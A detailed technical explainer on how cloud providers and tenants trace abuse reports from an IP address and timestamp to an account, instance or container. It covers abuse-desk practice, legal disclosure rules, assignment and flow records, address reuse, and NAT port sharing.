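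The percentages are also rough. A notice about spam could match an unrelated report about the same address, and in doubtful cases the researchers assumed that the company had notified its client. About a third of the notices (3,120 of 9,227) matched no report, probably in part because the company had deleted emails. The researchers treated these notices as if they had a matching report. Correcting for these problems would probably still leave the 2.6% figure low.

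The researchers could match 86% of the reports to a client using the company's own records, so in most cases the company could have found out whom to contact but didn't.

The company's response depended heavily on who sent the report. It notified clients about 84% of Spamhaus's reports of botnet servers and 60% of its spam reports. Many mail servers reject email from addresses on Spamhaus's blocklist, and if a hosting company does nothing, Spamhaus can extend a listing to neighbouring addresses and eventually to the whole network. In December 2011, the company complained to a client that this had happened and that thousands of people couldn't send email. This pressure helps explain why spam got more attention than C2 servers and DDoS attacks, despite its lower priority in the M3AAWG table.

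Reports from Netcraft and PhishLabs, which check phishing pages carefully before reporting them, also often led to notices (72% and 54%, respectively). The company paid much less attention to Fail2Ban, a program that blocks machines after repeated failed logins and can email complaints automatically. Fail2Ban sent at least 57,562 reports, 39% of the category that includes password guessing, and they rarely led to a notice. The Paris company's report would have been unlikely to lead to a notice there, especially if a program had sent it.

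The company notified clients about 66% of reports of child abuse material in 2019 and 85% in 2020, while the Dutch government was pressuring hosting companies. The company had set up a website for these reports, and 94% of reports submitted there led to a quick notice, which explains the median of zero hours. The Canadian service CyberTip kept sending email and got more than 38,000 automatic replies with instructions to use the website.

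Even when it sent a notice, the company didn't always want the abuse to stop. After repeated complaints from the English Premier League about illegal football streams, it asked a client for permission to move the server to a "more offshore" address. It also helped spammers send email through addresses that weren't on a blocklist. But clients with a botnet server on Spamhaus's list had six hours to deal with it before an automatic suspension. The researchers found only four clients whose contracts the company ended over abuse, all because of DDoS attacks, which harmed its own network.

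This company is not representative of the hyperscalers, the handful of firms that run the largest clouds. Investigators had seized its records because it was under suspicion, and Bijmans and colleagues don't claim that its numbers apply to the rest of the industry. Fewer than five people dealt with its clients, and the data end in 2020. AWS, Google and Microsoft have far larger security teams, look for abuse automatically, and have more to lose from a reputation for tolerating it. They also receive far more reports. Their notification rates could be much higher than 2.6%, but we can't tell from this study how much higher, or whether they also neglect individual reporters.

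One complaint about Microsoft does resemble what happened at the Dutch company. In *Abusive traffic from Azure but Microsoft does not*, a forum post from October 2022, a network operator counted 164 million requests from a single Azure address since June. The operator sent two reports, and Microsoft closed each within a minute of opening the ticket, with a standard reply that customers control what they run. The operator suspected software had closed them, and had no way of knowing whether Microsoft had forwarded the complaint to the customer.

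### Trusted reporters

M3AAWG advises abuse desks to consider a faster lane for reporters whose work they trust, which lets staff spend less time checking for errors and fakes. Under this advice, desks still rank reports by severity, so a DDoS attack should come before a spam complaint, even one from the most trusted reporter.

Bijmans and colleagues suggest that people consider sending abuse reports to an organisation such as Spamhaus or Netcraft, which may get a better response than they would. This might work less well with a hyperscaler. Spamhaus could threaten to list the Dutch company's whole network because few outsiders depended on it, whereas blocking all of Amazon's addresses would cut mail administrators off from a large part of the internet. A hyperscaler may still respond to trusted reporters because their reports are accurate.

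The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, gives trusted reporters a legal status. A national authority can designate an organisation as a trusted flagger for its area of expertise. Online platforms must then prioritise its notices of illegal content and decide on them without undue delay, though they may still disagree with the flagger.

This duty covers services that spread users' content to the public, such as social networks and marketplaces. A cloud that only rents out machines generally doesn't count as an online platform, so the Act doesn't require it to prioritize a trusted flagger's report about a C2 server, though it may choose to. Under another part of the Act, all hosting services, including clouds, must let people report illegal content electronically and tell those who leave contact details what they decided. A phishing page fits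 this procedure easily, but it's less clear that a stream of password guesses counts as content.

### What the provider discloses

Outside such rules, a reporter may learn very little. AWS may ask the reporter for more details but keeps the customer's details private. Google promises a "prompt response" on its form without saying what the response will contain. Microsoft doesn't promise on its reporting page to tell reporters the outcome. M3AAWG recommends that abuse desks write to the reporter again when the problem is solved, but mainly in prominent cases.

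Reporters therefore often have to judge the outcome from their own logs. If the password guessing stops, the provider may have suspended the machine, the customer may have cleaned it, or the attacker may have moved on to another target.

A provider doesn't need a court order to suspend a machine, since its contract with the customer allows it to. Giving the customer's identity to the police is another matter. In the United States the main law is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which sets different requirements for different information:

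- With a subpoena, investigators can obtain basic subscriber details: the name, postal address, session times, means of payment and any temporarily assigned IP address.
- For most other records about the customer, they need a court order, and must give specific facts showing that the records are relevant to a criminal investigation.
- For content, such as the files on a rented disk, providers generally insist on a search warrant, for which a judge has to find probable cause.

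AWS promises customers that it will disclose their content only when the law or a binding order requires it, and that it will tell them about the demand unless that would be illegal. A separate privacy notice covers their names and payment details.

The victim of an attack can't get a search warrant. The Act lets a provider give private parties customer records other than content, so when AWS refuses to name a customer, it is following its own policy and any other privacy law that applies. A victim can sue an unknown defendant and ask the court to subpoena the customer's name, but that takes much longer than an abuse report, and the name may be false.

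A US provider may give a government agency both records and content without a subpoena or warrant if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. An attack that is disabling equipment in an intensive care unit could qualify, but the theft of a company's database normally wouldn't, however valuable the data. Disclosure is voluntary, so an agency that fails to convince the provider has to go to court.

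The EU's Digital Services Act goes further by requiring a hosting provider that suspects a crime threatening someone's life or safety to promptly inform the authorities and give them the relevant information it has.

In less urgent cases, the records may disappear before investigators get their order. US authorities can require a provider to preserve the records it has for 90 days and can extend this for another 90, but a private victim can only ask the provider to keep them.

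## Matching an address and a time to an account and instance

To match a complaint to a customer, the provider searches its assignment records for the address and time, and follows the matching record to an instance and an account. Then, if it can, it checks whether the instance sent the traffic.

### The lookup

An assignment record covers the period from when the provider gives the address to a network interface (the instance's virtual network card) until the provider takes the address back. The complaint covers the period from the first logged attempt to the last. The provider needs every record whose period overlaps the complaint's, and two periods overlap if each starts before the other ends.

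The reporter's clock may be slightly wrong, so the search should begin a little earlier and finish a little later than the complaint. The procedure might look like this:

```
trace(address, first, last, target, port, margin):
    begin = first - margin
    end   = last + margin
    matches = empty list

    for each assignment record of address:
        if record.from < end and record.until > begin:
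            instance = the instance using record.interface at that time
            flows = traffic from record.interface
                    to target and port between begin and end
            add (record.account, instance, flows) to matches

    if matches is empty:
        return "nobody held the address"
    if exactly one match has flows:
        return its account and instance
    otherwise:
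        return all matches for a person to review
```

If a customer still holds the address, `record.until` is the present moment.

Take the Paris company's report again. It described password guesses from 203.0.113.25 against port 22 on 198.51.100.7, between 14:07:31 and 14:19:02 UTC on 3 November 2026. Suppose the provider has these invented records for the address that day:

| Account | Instance | Interface | Held from (UTC) | Held until (UTC) |
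|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | vm-17 | nic-301 | 09:12:40 | 13:31:05 |
| Birch | vm-42 | nic-558 | 14:02:18 | 14:26:50 |
| Cedar | vm-88 | nic-760 | 14:58:33 | Still held |

With a margin of two minutes, the search covers 14:05:31 to 14:21:02. Alder lost the address before this window and Cedar didn't get it until after, so only Birch's record overlaps. The interface in that record, nic-558, belongs to vm-42.

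The provider then searches the flow records of nic-558. If they show a TCP connection at 14:07:31 from port 51514 to port 22 on the Paris server, the complaint is almost certainly genuine and vm-42 sent the traffic. If the flow records are complete and contain no traffic to Paris, somebody forged the packets or made up the log. If the provider has no flow records for that day, Birch is still the only candidate, but the complaint is unconfirmed.

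Birch held the address for less than 25 minutes. By the time anyone reads the complaint, Cedar has the address and vm-42 may no longer exist. An abuse desk that looked up only the current holder would write to Cedar. With the assignment record, the provider can suspend Birch's account and any other machines it is running, even after Birch has deleted vm-42.

Suppose the administrator had copied the times from a clock set to Paris time, which in November is an hour ahead of UTC, and left out the time zone. The provider would search around 15:07 UTC and find Cedar. The flow records would show no connection from nic-760 to the Paris server, which should stop the desk from accusing Cedar. The desk could then search the whole day's traffic from 203.0.113.25 for the Paris server's address, and would find that Birch had connected to it an hour earlier.

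Some customers reserve an address, which stays with their account until they release it. They can move it between their instances, so the provider needs to record each move, or it may stop the wrong instance.

### Why the provider has this information

In a cloud, the customers' networks exist only in software. Two customers' machines that both use the private address 10.0.0.5 may run on the same physical computer, called the host. An ordinary network switch couldn't reliably deliver a packet for 10.0.0.5 to the right one. Software on the sender's host therefore wraps the packet in another one, addressed to the recipient's host, and software there unwraps it. To do this, the provider has to keep an up-to-date table of which host each customer's machines run on. If an entry is wrong, that customer's traffic doesn't reach the right machine.

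*Andromeda* (Dalton, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) describes how Google does this. The part of the system that decides where traffic goes keeps the current location of every virtual machine. Each machine's entry can list its private address and external addresses. When a customer creates a machine, a program on the host connects it to a port on a software switch and updates the central record of which machine uses which port. The system typically takes 184 milliseconds to process a change, such as a new machine, and program the network, and 99% of changes take less than 0.6 seconds. Google's live records should therefore be accurate to about a second, which is more than precise enough for an abuse report.

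Google can also move a running virtual machine to another host, for instance to repair the first one. The machine typically pauses for 65 milliseconds, and its connections stay open. An abuse desk can ignore the move when it looks for the account, since the customer and instance haven't changed. But anyone examining the attacking machine's memory needs to know which host it is running on now.

Microsoft's design is similar. *VFP* (Firestone, 2017) describes a software switch that Microsoft had installed on more than a million hosts. Each virtual machine's network card connects to its own port on the switch, where the switch applies Microsoft's rules for that machine. One set of rules uses a directory to translate a customer's private addresses into physical ones. Another translates between a public address and the machine behind it, and the switch has to track each open connection so that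 it can reverse the translation for replies.

AWS has published less. *VPC and Accompanying Features*, a page AWS now keeps only for historical reference, explains that the network checks the source and destination of every flow against a rule before delivering it. When a machine sends a request to find out which machine on its network has a certain address, AWS's software looks up the answer in a database, and the request never crosses the physical network. Amazon engineers have called this database the mapping service in public talks.

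An investigator who has found the right host must still work out which customer was using it. Amazon's Lambda service runs short programs for customers, each in a small virtual machine. *The invisible engineering behind Lambda’s network* (All Things Distributed, 2026) reports that one host can now have 4,000 separate networks for these virtual machines. When a program connects to its customer's private network, every packet carries a number that identifies that private network. Amazon sets up the connections in advance with placeholder numbers, because it doesn't yet know which customers will need them, and swaps in the real number when a program starts. Amazon also cleans and reuses the host's networks, so a network's position on the host, like a public IP address, identifies a customer only when combined with a time.

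The same software makes it hard for one tenant to impersonate another. Google inserts cryptographic tokens into packet headers to prevent forgery inside its own network. *Secure IP Address Allocation at Cloud Scale* (Pauley, Domico and colleagues, 2025) notes that cloud providers generally translate between public and private addresses themselves, so a tenant can't forge a public address. If packets really left the cloud from 203.0.113.25 at 14:07:31, they came from whichever interface held that address at that time.

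### What the published designs leave open

These designs explain how a cloud delivers packets now, but an abuse desk needs to know which account and instance held an address at an earlier time. Dalton and colleagues and Firestone wrote for network engineers and didn't describe the tools that abuse desks use. We can only infer that a provider keeps a searchable history of its assignments, though the inference is safe.

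The best evidence that AWS keeps a history of address assignments is that it attributes abuse reports partly by who held the address at the time. Any cloud that charges for public addresses by the hour also has to record when each customer had one. According to Pauley and colleagues, AWS tags each address with its previous tenant, so that a customer can recover a released address if nobody else has taken it. That tag alone wouldn't be enough for an abuse desk, because the next tenant's tag would replace it.

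The history is also small enough to keep. Pauley and colleagues estimate that the largest cloud regions can reassign at most a few thousand addresses per second. At 3,000 per second, the provider would add about 260 million records a day. A database that sorts these records by address and time can still find the few relevant ones almost immediately.

Outsiders don't know how long AWS, Google and Microsoft keep these records, or whether abuse desk staff can search them directly. The records will probably still exist if a complaint arrives a day after the attack, but they may be gone if it arrives two years later.

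### Flow records from the provider and from the customer

The provider can usually identify the account without flow records, but it needs them to confirm the attack. Its network software measures traffic all the time but doesn't necessarily keep a list of past connections.

In Google's system, the software on each host counts the traffic in every flow and collects the totals periodically. The hosts also report heavy use so that Google can route busy connections more directly. To save work, the software identifies a flow by its addresses and protocol, and includes the ports only when it has to. The totals may therefore show that vm-42 contacted the Paris server but not which source port it used. The shorter form is typical of traffic between Google's own virtual machines, so the records of traffic to the internet may be more detailed. Google also has a processing stage for denial of service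 and abuse detection that enforces access rules on traffic to the internet, but Dalton and colleagues don't explain what it logs.

Microsoft's switch continuously uploads more than 300 performance counters and extensive flow statistics to a central monitoring service. Engineers can use them to see dropped traffic and broken connections on a single virtual machine. The switch also tracks each TCP connection, but it discards its record when the connection ends. Whether Microsoft can find an individual password guess a week later depends on what it has copied elsewhere, which Firestone doesn't specify.

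Customers can also keep their own flow logs, but they must switch them on. AWS's *Flow logs basics* says a customer can create one for a whole virtual network, part of a network, or a single interface. According to AWS's *Flow log records*, each record normally covers one five-tuple on one interface during a set window. The window is up to 10 minutes by default, or a minute or less for instances that use AWS's Nitro hardware. The customer can choose to include AWS's identifiers for the account, instance and interface in the records.

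A password guesser that opens a new connection for each guess normally uses a new source port each time, so every connection has a different five-tuple and gets its own record. The 412 failed logins in Paris could therefore have left hundreds of records on the sending side. In AWS's logs, those records would show the sender's private address, such as 10.0.0.5. The customer needs to know which instance had the public address at the time before searching for that instance's private address.

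A connection may have happened even if the flow log has no record of it. AWS's *Flow log limitations* warns that AWS may skip some records because of internal errors or capacity shortages. But if hundreds of connections have no record, it is much more likely that they never happened.

Customer logs are least likely to exist for the machines an investigator needs to trace. Someone who rents a machine to attack others has no reason to log the attack, and a small business whose server gets hacked may not know about flow logs. Turning them on after a complaint arrives doesn't recover records of earlier traffic.

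AWS can generate flow data even if the customer never set up flow logs. AWS's *GuardDuty foundational data sources* describes a threat-detection service that, once the customer enables it, analyses a separate copy of the customer's flow data. This does not show that AWS stores such data for every account or lets its abuse desk search it.

### How addresses pass between customers

Because IPv4 addresses are scarce, cloud providers reuse them. Pauley and McDaniel's *Cloud Squatting* notes that IPv6, the newer system, has so many addresses that a provider never needs to give one to a second customer. If a provider never reassigns an IPv6 address, even a complaint with the wrong date leads to the right account.

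The largest published measurement of address reuse comes from Pauley, McDaniel and other researchers at Penn State, who wanted to know how much data still arrives at an address after the customer it was meant for has left. Beginning in March 2021, they rented servers in AWS's northern Virginia region, kept each for 10 minutes and recorded whatever arrived. The servers neither requested nor sent data, according to Penn State's *Cloud server leasing can leave sensitive data up for grabs* (2022).

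*Measuring and Mitigating the Risk of IP Reuse on Public Clouds* (2022) describes running more than 3 million servers over 101 days, for 10 minutes each, and receiving 1.5 million different addresses, 56% of those available. That is an average of only about 200 servers running at once, so a single customer with a modest number of machines could pass through more than half of the pool in just over three months. An attacker who did the same would leave behind complaints about a huge number of addresses that other customers would then receive.

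The researchers chose the 10 minutes themselves, so the experiment doesn't measure how long ordinary customers keep an address. It found that addresses continue to receive traffic meant for earlier tenants. The servers received over 5 million messages from cloud services, some containing financial transactions or people's locations. The team also found 5,446 domains that an attacker could have exploited because they still pointed to addresses their owners had given up.

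Lingering traffic of this kind could also mislead a researcher tracking a botnet. Infected computers may keep contacting the address of a C2 server after the operator has released that address. A researcher who sees this traffic could record the time accurately and still report the new tenant for running a C2 server that no longer exists. The researcher should check whether the machine at the address answers the infected computers with commands.

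How often such mix-ups happen depends partly on how the provider chooses addresses. Earlier measurements cited by Pauley and colleagues found that AWS picks at random from addresses that have been free for at least 30 minutes. Microsoft and Google also appeared to choose at random.

Pauley and colleagues wanted to make it harder for attackers to collect addresses. They simulated a pool in which tenants together held up to about 680,000 addresses at once, with demand rising and falling each day. After 180 days of normal use, an attacker spent 30 days taking up to 60 addresses per account, for 10 minutes each. The researchers compared four policies:

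- Random choice, as the clouds do now.
- Choosing the address that has been free the longest.
- Tagging, which gives customers back their own old addresses where possible.
- Segmentation, which adds to tagging by giving customers who tend to keep addresses briefly the ones that others also kept briefly.

The researchers measured how often the attacker got a new address that an earlier tenant's systems were still sending data to. Against an attacker with unlimited accounts, tagging reduced this by 46% compared with random choice, and segmentation reduced it by 84%.

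The policies would also affect mistaken abuse complaints, though the researchers didn't measure those. Choosing the address that has been free the longest would lengthen the gap between tenants, so a small error in the time would be less likely to point to the next tenant. With tagging, an address more often returns to the same tenant, so a wrong time may still lead to the right account.

Under segmentation, the system would at first treat an honest new customer like an attacker, because the customer has no record of keeping addresses for long. Pauley and colleagues acknowledge that new customers might get more than their share of addresses that attackers had used. Those customers would then be the most likely to receive complaints about someone else's activity. The major clouds had not adopted segmentation when the paper came out.

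### The odds of accusing the wrong tenant

A simple model shows how much the accuracy of the time matters. Suppose that an address changes hands at random moments, and that tenants keep it for an average time T. In a very short period of length d, the chance of a change is about d/T. A longer window w consists of many such periods, and the chance of getting through all of them without a change is exp(−w/T). The chance of at least one change is therefore

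1 − exp(−w/T).

The window can be the length of the attack or the size of an error in the reported time.

| Average time a tenant keeps the address | Chance of a change in 10 minutes | Chance of a change in one hour |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 0.7% | 4% |
| 30 minutes | 28% | 86% |

A complaint with a timestamp that is off by an hour usually still leads to the right tenant if tenants keep addresses for a day on average, but probably leads to the wrong one if they keep them for half an hour. One-hour errors are easy to make, since they can come from a missing time zone or a clock that someone forgot to change when daylight saving time ended.

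But the model assumes that the next tenant gets the address immediately, which makes small errors look more dangerous than they are at AWS. If an address stays free for at least 30 minutes, a provider working with a time that is 10 minutes off will find either the right tenant or nobody. In the invented example, suppose Birch's last attempt was at 14:25 but a slow batch of logs gave it as 14:35. The search would return no holder, and the desk would know something was wrong with the time.

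The gap also makes larger errors less likely to point to the wrong tenant. A one-hour error can point to the next tenant only if the tenant responsible releases the address within the first 30 minutes, because the address then stays free for at least 30 more. That lowers the chance from 86% to at most 63% if tenants keep addresses for half an hour on average, and from 4% to about 2% if they keep them for a day. The real figures should be lower still, because many addresses stay free for longer than the minimum.

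A provider running out of addresses may not be able to maintain the gap between uses of an address. In Pauley and colleagues' simulations, once more than 97% of the pool was in use at the busiest times, no policy could consistently leave addresses free for 30 minutes. The gap also doesn't apply when a customer moves a reserved address between its own machines, so a wrong time can lead to the right account but the wrong instance.

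Tenants also vary widely. Some keep an address for years, while others run a job for a few minutes and leave. An attacker who switches machines every 10 minutes to avoid blocklists is much easier to confuse with the next tenant than the model suggests for a typical customer. The provider doesn't have to rely on averages, because its assignment records show exactly when each address changed tenants. If the address didn't change tenants within several hours of the reported time, a one-hour error makes no difference. If it did change close to that time, the desk should check the flow records before it suspends anyone.

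### From the account to a person

The lookup has led to the account Birch, but the name and payment details on the account may be false or belong to someone else. The provider usually also has a phone number and the IP addresses used to log in.

Pauley and colleagues assume that a determined attacker can get many accounts by stealing other customers' login details or by opening new accounts with stolen or privacy-protecting card numbers and a virtual private network (VPN) to hide their location. Both methods mislead investigators. The billing details on a stolen account belong to a real customer, who may be able to help by identifying logins that weren't theirs. If the attacker opened the account with a stolen card, the cardholder may never have heard of the cloud provider.

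The provider can still use false details to connect accounts. If someone opened Birch and 20 other accounts with the same card, phone number or login address, the provider can suspend all of them without knowing who that person is. A careful attacker will avoid reusing these details. Pauley and colleagues assumed the worst case, in which the provider can't tell that the accounts belong together.

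Governments have tried to make information about customers' identities more reliable. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would require American cloud companies to verify who their foreign customers are. Companies would collect each customer's name, address, email address, phone number and means of payment, along with the IP addresses used to access the account. They would have to keep this information for two years after the account closed, and ensure that their foreign resellers did the same. Companies with a strong enough programme for preventing abuse could apply for an exemption.

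The proposal's legal basis is an order that President Trump signed in January 2021. The proposal also included a duty, from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, to report foreign customers who train certain powerful AI models. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 but left his own in place. Comments closed in April 2024, and by mid-2025 the department had not issued a final rule, so cloud companies did not have to comply with the proposal.

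India has had a broader rule since 2022, covering IP address assignments as well as customers' identities, whereas the US proposal is mainly about identity. India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, ordered data centres, cloud companies and VPN services to record each customer's verified name and contact details, dates of hire and assigned IP addresses. The companies have to keep these records for at least five years after a customer leaves.

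Verification catches invented names more easily than stolen ones. A criminal may pass by using a good scan of someone else's passport or by paying a real person to open the account. The US proposal is also weak because it applies only to foreign customers, so a foreign attacker who signs up with a stolen American identity may look like a domestic customer and avoid the check entirely. The login addresses may then be more useful to investigators than the name, unless they belong to a VPN or a hijacked machine.

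## Telling apart workloads that share one address

The trace from 203.0.113.25 to Birch's machine vm-42 worked because only vm-42 used that address. Many cloud machines have no public address of their own and send their traffic out through a shared one. The assignment record then leads only to the system that holds the shared address, and the investigator still has to find which machine behind it sent the traffic.

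### How NAT rewrites a connection

Suppose Birch had instead put 200 machines behind a NAT gateway, a service that sends all their traffic out from 203.0.113.25. One of them, at the private address 10.0.0.5, tries a password on the Paris server:

1. The machine sends a packet from 10.0.0.5, port 40122, to 198.51.100.7, port 22.
2. The gateway picks a public port, 51514, and changes the packet's source to 203.0.113.25, port 51514. It notes both versions in a translation table.
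3. The Paris server logs the new source and sends its answer there.
4. The gateway finds the connection in its table, changes the answer's destination back to 10.0.0.5, port 40122, and delivers it.
5. When the connection closes, the gateway drops the entry and can later use the port again.

At 14:07:31 the table might contain these entries:

| Private source | Public source | Destination |
|---|---|---|
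| 10.0.0.5:40122 | 203.0.113.25:51514 | 198.51.100.7:22 |
| 10.0.0.9:40122 | 203.0.113.25:51515 | 198.51.100.7:22 |
| 10.0.0.31:52200 | 203.0.113.25:51514 | 192.0.2.80:443 |

The administrator in Paris can't see the first column. M3AAWG's *Network Address Translation* points out that servers elsewhere on the internet can log only the public addresses and ports.

The machine at 10.0.0.9 is running a legitimate backup to the same Paris server, so the gateway has to give it a different public port from the attacker's. But 10.0.0.31 can share public port 51514 with the attacker at the same time, because it is connected to a different server and the gateway can tell the replies apart by which server sent them. The public address and port therefore match two machines, and you also need the destination to tell them apart.

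A busy port can have many more than two connections. An Azure gateway can handle 2 million connections at once, according to Microsoft, and has 64,512 TCP ports for each public address. At full load with a single address, each port would carry about 31 TCP connections on average.

Even the full five-tuple can match two different machines at different times. In an example from Microsoft's *Source Network Address Translation (SNAT) with Azure NAT Gateway*, one machine connects to a server through public port 1234 and disconnects, then another machine connects to the same server through the same port. Azure waits 65 seconds after an ordinary disconnection before reusing a port for the same destination, but only 16 seconds after an abrupt one.

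A report with the full five-tuple but only a rough time could therefore match both machines, but this rarely happens because Azure picks ports at random. If 10.0.0.9 had also made 412 connections to the Paris server that day, the chance that at least one of them used port 51514 would be about 412/64,512, or 0.6%.

### How many machines fit behind one address

There are 65,536 port numbers, and the gateways of all three big clouds leave out the first 1,024, which leaves 64,512. Google Cloud's *IP addresses and ports* explains that by default its public gateways reserve a fixed block of 64 ports for each machine. The number of machines that fit behind one address is therefore

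64,512 / 64 = 1,008.

If an abuse report omits the source port, up to 1,008 machines sharing the address could have sent the traffic. Including the port lets anyone with a record of the port blocks assigned to each machine identify the right one, whatever the destination was.

Tenants can change the block size. With 4,096 ports per machine, only 15 machines can share an address. Machines that have a range of private addresses, as is common when they run containers, get at least 1,024 ports each, so at most 63 can share one. Google also offers blocks that start at 32 ports and double when a machine is about to run out. Up to 2,016 machines can then share an address, but ports can pass from one machine to another, so the record of the blocks has to include times.

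Azure's NAT gateway gives any machine any free port instead of reserving a block of ports for each machine. Every machine behind the gateway is therefore a candidate, and the port can't narrow the list without a record of the individual connection. AWS's *NAT gateway basics* likewise gives a limit for each address but none for each machine.

| | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable ports per address | 64,512 | 64,512 | 64,512 |
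| Ports per machine | No limit stated | 64 by default | Any that are free |
| Simultaneous connections to one destination | 55,000 per address | One for each of the machine's ports | 50,000 per address |
| Addresses per gateway | 2 by default, up to 8 | Added automatically by default | Up to 16 |

AWS also has a regional gateway that automatically adds addresses, up to 32 in each availability zone (one or more data centres within a region).

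### Who can find the workload

| Arrangement | The assignment record leads to | Who can find the workload |
|---|---|---|
| A tenant's own NAT gateway | The tenant's account | The tenant, if it has logs, and perhaps the provider |
| Shared addresses run by the provider | The provider's own service | The provider |
| A platform that rents out containers | The platform's account | The platform |

If Birch runs its own gateway, the gateway's address belongs to Birch's account, and Birch has to find the machine. The provider's network software does the translating, so the provider could in principle find it too, but outsiders don't know whether it keeps records of old translations.

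Some services, such as Azure App Service, which hosts websites and other applications, run customers' code behind addresses that belong to the provider. Microsoft's *App Service networking features* explains that each deployment serves many customers, and that all apps in a deployment that run on the same type of machine share outgoing addresses. An assignment record for one of these addresses would lead to App Service but not to a customer. Most customers can look up the addresses their app might use, which helps them rule themselves out but can't show who was responsible.

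App Service instances sit behind load balancers that customers can't see, and each instance starts with 128 ports. If these come from the usual 64,512 per address, 504 instances can share one address, and each could belong to a different customer. If an abuse report omits the source port, Microsoft might not know whose account to suspend.

Google's Cloud Run, which runs containers on demand, normally uses a changing pool of addresses, so Google needs to know which service was using an address at the time of the reported abuse. According to Google Cloud's *Static outbound IP address*, customers who want a fixed address have to configure the service to use one.

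Azure also used to give virtual machines a hidden public address if their owner hadn't set up any outgoing connection. Microsoft owned these addresses and could change them unexpectedly. Most new networks no longer get them by default, but existing networks keep them (aimeelittleton, 2026, *Private subnets by default in Azure Virtual Networks*). Microsoft presumably knows which machine has which address, but a customer who receives a complaint about one may not recognise it.

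Other companies rent machines from a cloud provider and use them to sell containers or sandboxes, which are isolated environments for running code. Modal is one such company, and a hijacked container belonging to one of its customers was involved in the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face. The cloud provider sees the whole platform as one tenant and may never learn the names of the platform's users.

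On a platform like this, a connection may go through NAT twice. Suppose 10.0.0.5 runs 100 containers for 100 users, and the container at 172.17.0.4 guesses the password. The machine first replaces the container's address with its own, and then the cloud's gateway replaces that with 203.0.113.25. The cloud's records can show that the connection came from 10.0.0.5, but not which container made it.

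To find the container, the platform needs the machine's own translation table, which normally contains only current or very recent connections. It also needs to know who was using the container at the time, because a sandbox may exist for just a few seconds. If the platform has kept neither record, nobody can identify the user from the address, even with a complete and accurate report.

Tenants who run containers through Amazon ECS can have AWS add the container's identifier to their flow logs. A platform that runs containers with its own software has to build something similar.

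### What the tenant's logs contain

Google's gateway log is the easiest to use. Each entry lists a connection's private and public addresses and ports, its destination, and the machine's name. If Birch had such a log, it could search for port 51514 and the Paris server and find 10.0.0.5 immediately.

The log is optional, however, and Google caps it at 50 to 100 entries a second for each of a machine's virtual processors. Google Cloud's *Logs and metrics* warns that a missing entry doesn't prove that a connection never happened. The logged port may also be wrong. In *CloudNAT connection logging doesn't show post-NAT outgoing port number*, the user jogu described a 2024 case in which an entry gave the public port as 900, which Google's gateways don't use, and the destination had recorded a different port. This is only one user's report, but testing the log before relying on it would be sensible.

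On Azure, the tenant's logs don't contain the reported port. The gateway's log lists addresses and amounts of data but no ports. The virtual network's log includes ports, but only those the machine used before translation.

AWS records the two halves of the connection separately. In AWS's *Flow log record examples*, the record of traffic from the machine to the gateway contains the machine's private address, and the record of traffic from the gateway to the internet contains the reported port. Birch would have to pair the records by destination, time and amount of data. It would also need to have added the final destination to its log format, because the default format shows only the gateway as the destination in the first record.

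On AWS and Azure, the tenant therefore has to match connections by destination and time even if the reporter supplied the source port.

### Finding the machine without the source port

If the report has no source port, the tenant can search the flow records of all the machines behind the gateway for traffic to the target at the right time. Birch's search for connections to port 22 on the Paris server might produce this:

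| Machine | Connections | First seen (UTC) | Last seen (UTC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0.0.5 | 412 | 14:07 | 14:19 |
| 10.0.0.9 | 1 | 14:00 | 14:45 |
| The other 198 machines | 0 | | |

The destination alone rules out 198 machines, because few machines have any reason to contact a small company in Paris. The number of connections then points to 10.0.0.5. The amount of data also helps, since a backup usually transfers far more than a failed login.

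A tenant tracing a flood of traffic can start by ranking its machines by how much data they sent through the NAT gateway during the spike. AWS's *How do I find the top contributors to NAT gateway traffic* explains how. A machine taking part in a DDoS attack may well rank first, but a password guesser probably won't, because its guesses contain so little data. The ranking can also be badly incomplete. One customer commented that a gateway carried about 800 GB a day but the method accounted for only 3 GB over two days.

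Matching by destination works poorly if the target is popular. Hundreds of machines behind the same gateway may legitimately use a large website, so a complaint about one malicious request to it could fit any of them. The same problem arises when a small website uses a CDN, because the flow records contain the CDN's address, which thousands of other sites may share.

Very short attacks are also hard to trace to one workload. Most of the mail servers in HoneyLabs' sweep connected only once, so the tenant would have no distinctive number of connections to look for. Timestamps may not help either, because the start and end times in AWS's flow records can be up to 60 seconds late. If two machines contacted the same server a few seconds apart, the tenant may not be able to tell which sent the malicious request.

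If several machines match because they are all attacking, the tenant should stop them all. If there are no flow records, the tenant has to search the machines directly, and the attacker may already have deleted the one responsible.

### The experience of internet providers

Internet providers had this problem before cloud providers did. Many of them use carrier-grade NAT, which puts a large number of homes or phones behind one public address. *Issues with IP Address Sharing* (Ford, Boucadair and colleagues, IETF, 2011) lists the resulting problems, including traceability, spam, and "penalty boxes", which are temporary bans that a server imposes on an address after abuse. A ban on a shared address affects every subscriber behind it.

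The IETF draft on criminal investigations warned in 2018 that missing source ports were making it increasingly hard for police to identify suspects online. An internet provider that has only an address and a time to search by may have to give police a long list of subscribers, nearly all of them innocent.

A cloud tenant with 200 machines behind one address can trace abuse more easily than an internet provider can, because it owns the machines and can inspect them all. A platform with 200 users behind one address is more like the provider, since it would have to examine the activity of many uninvolved people to find one abuser.

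### The cost of keeping workloads apart

The most direct remedy is to log every address translation. *Deterministic Address Mapping to Reduce Logging in Carrier-Grade NAT Deployments* (Donley, 2014) explains that, to trace abuse, an internet provider has to match the private and public sides of every connection a subscriber makes. An entry in Google's log is about a kilobyte, so a machine writing 50 entries a second would produce about 4 GB of logs a day. The log may also show every server that the tenant's users contacted, which makes it a privacy risk.

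Fixed port blocks need far fewer records. Donley's proposal is to assign the ports by a formula, so that the provider can calculate which subscriber had a port instead of looking up the connection. For example, if a gateway gave out blocks of 64 ports in order, starting at port 1,024, then port 51514 would be in block

(51,514 − 1,024) / 64 = 788.9,

rounded down to 788. The port would belong to machine 788, counting from zero. The operator would only have to remember the formula and any changes to the list of machines. Google assigns its blocks randomly, so it can't use this calculation, but a record of each machine's block is still much smaller than a record of each connection.

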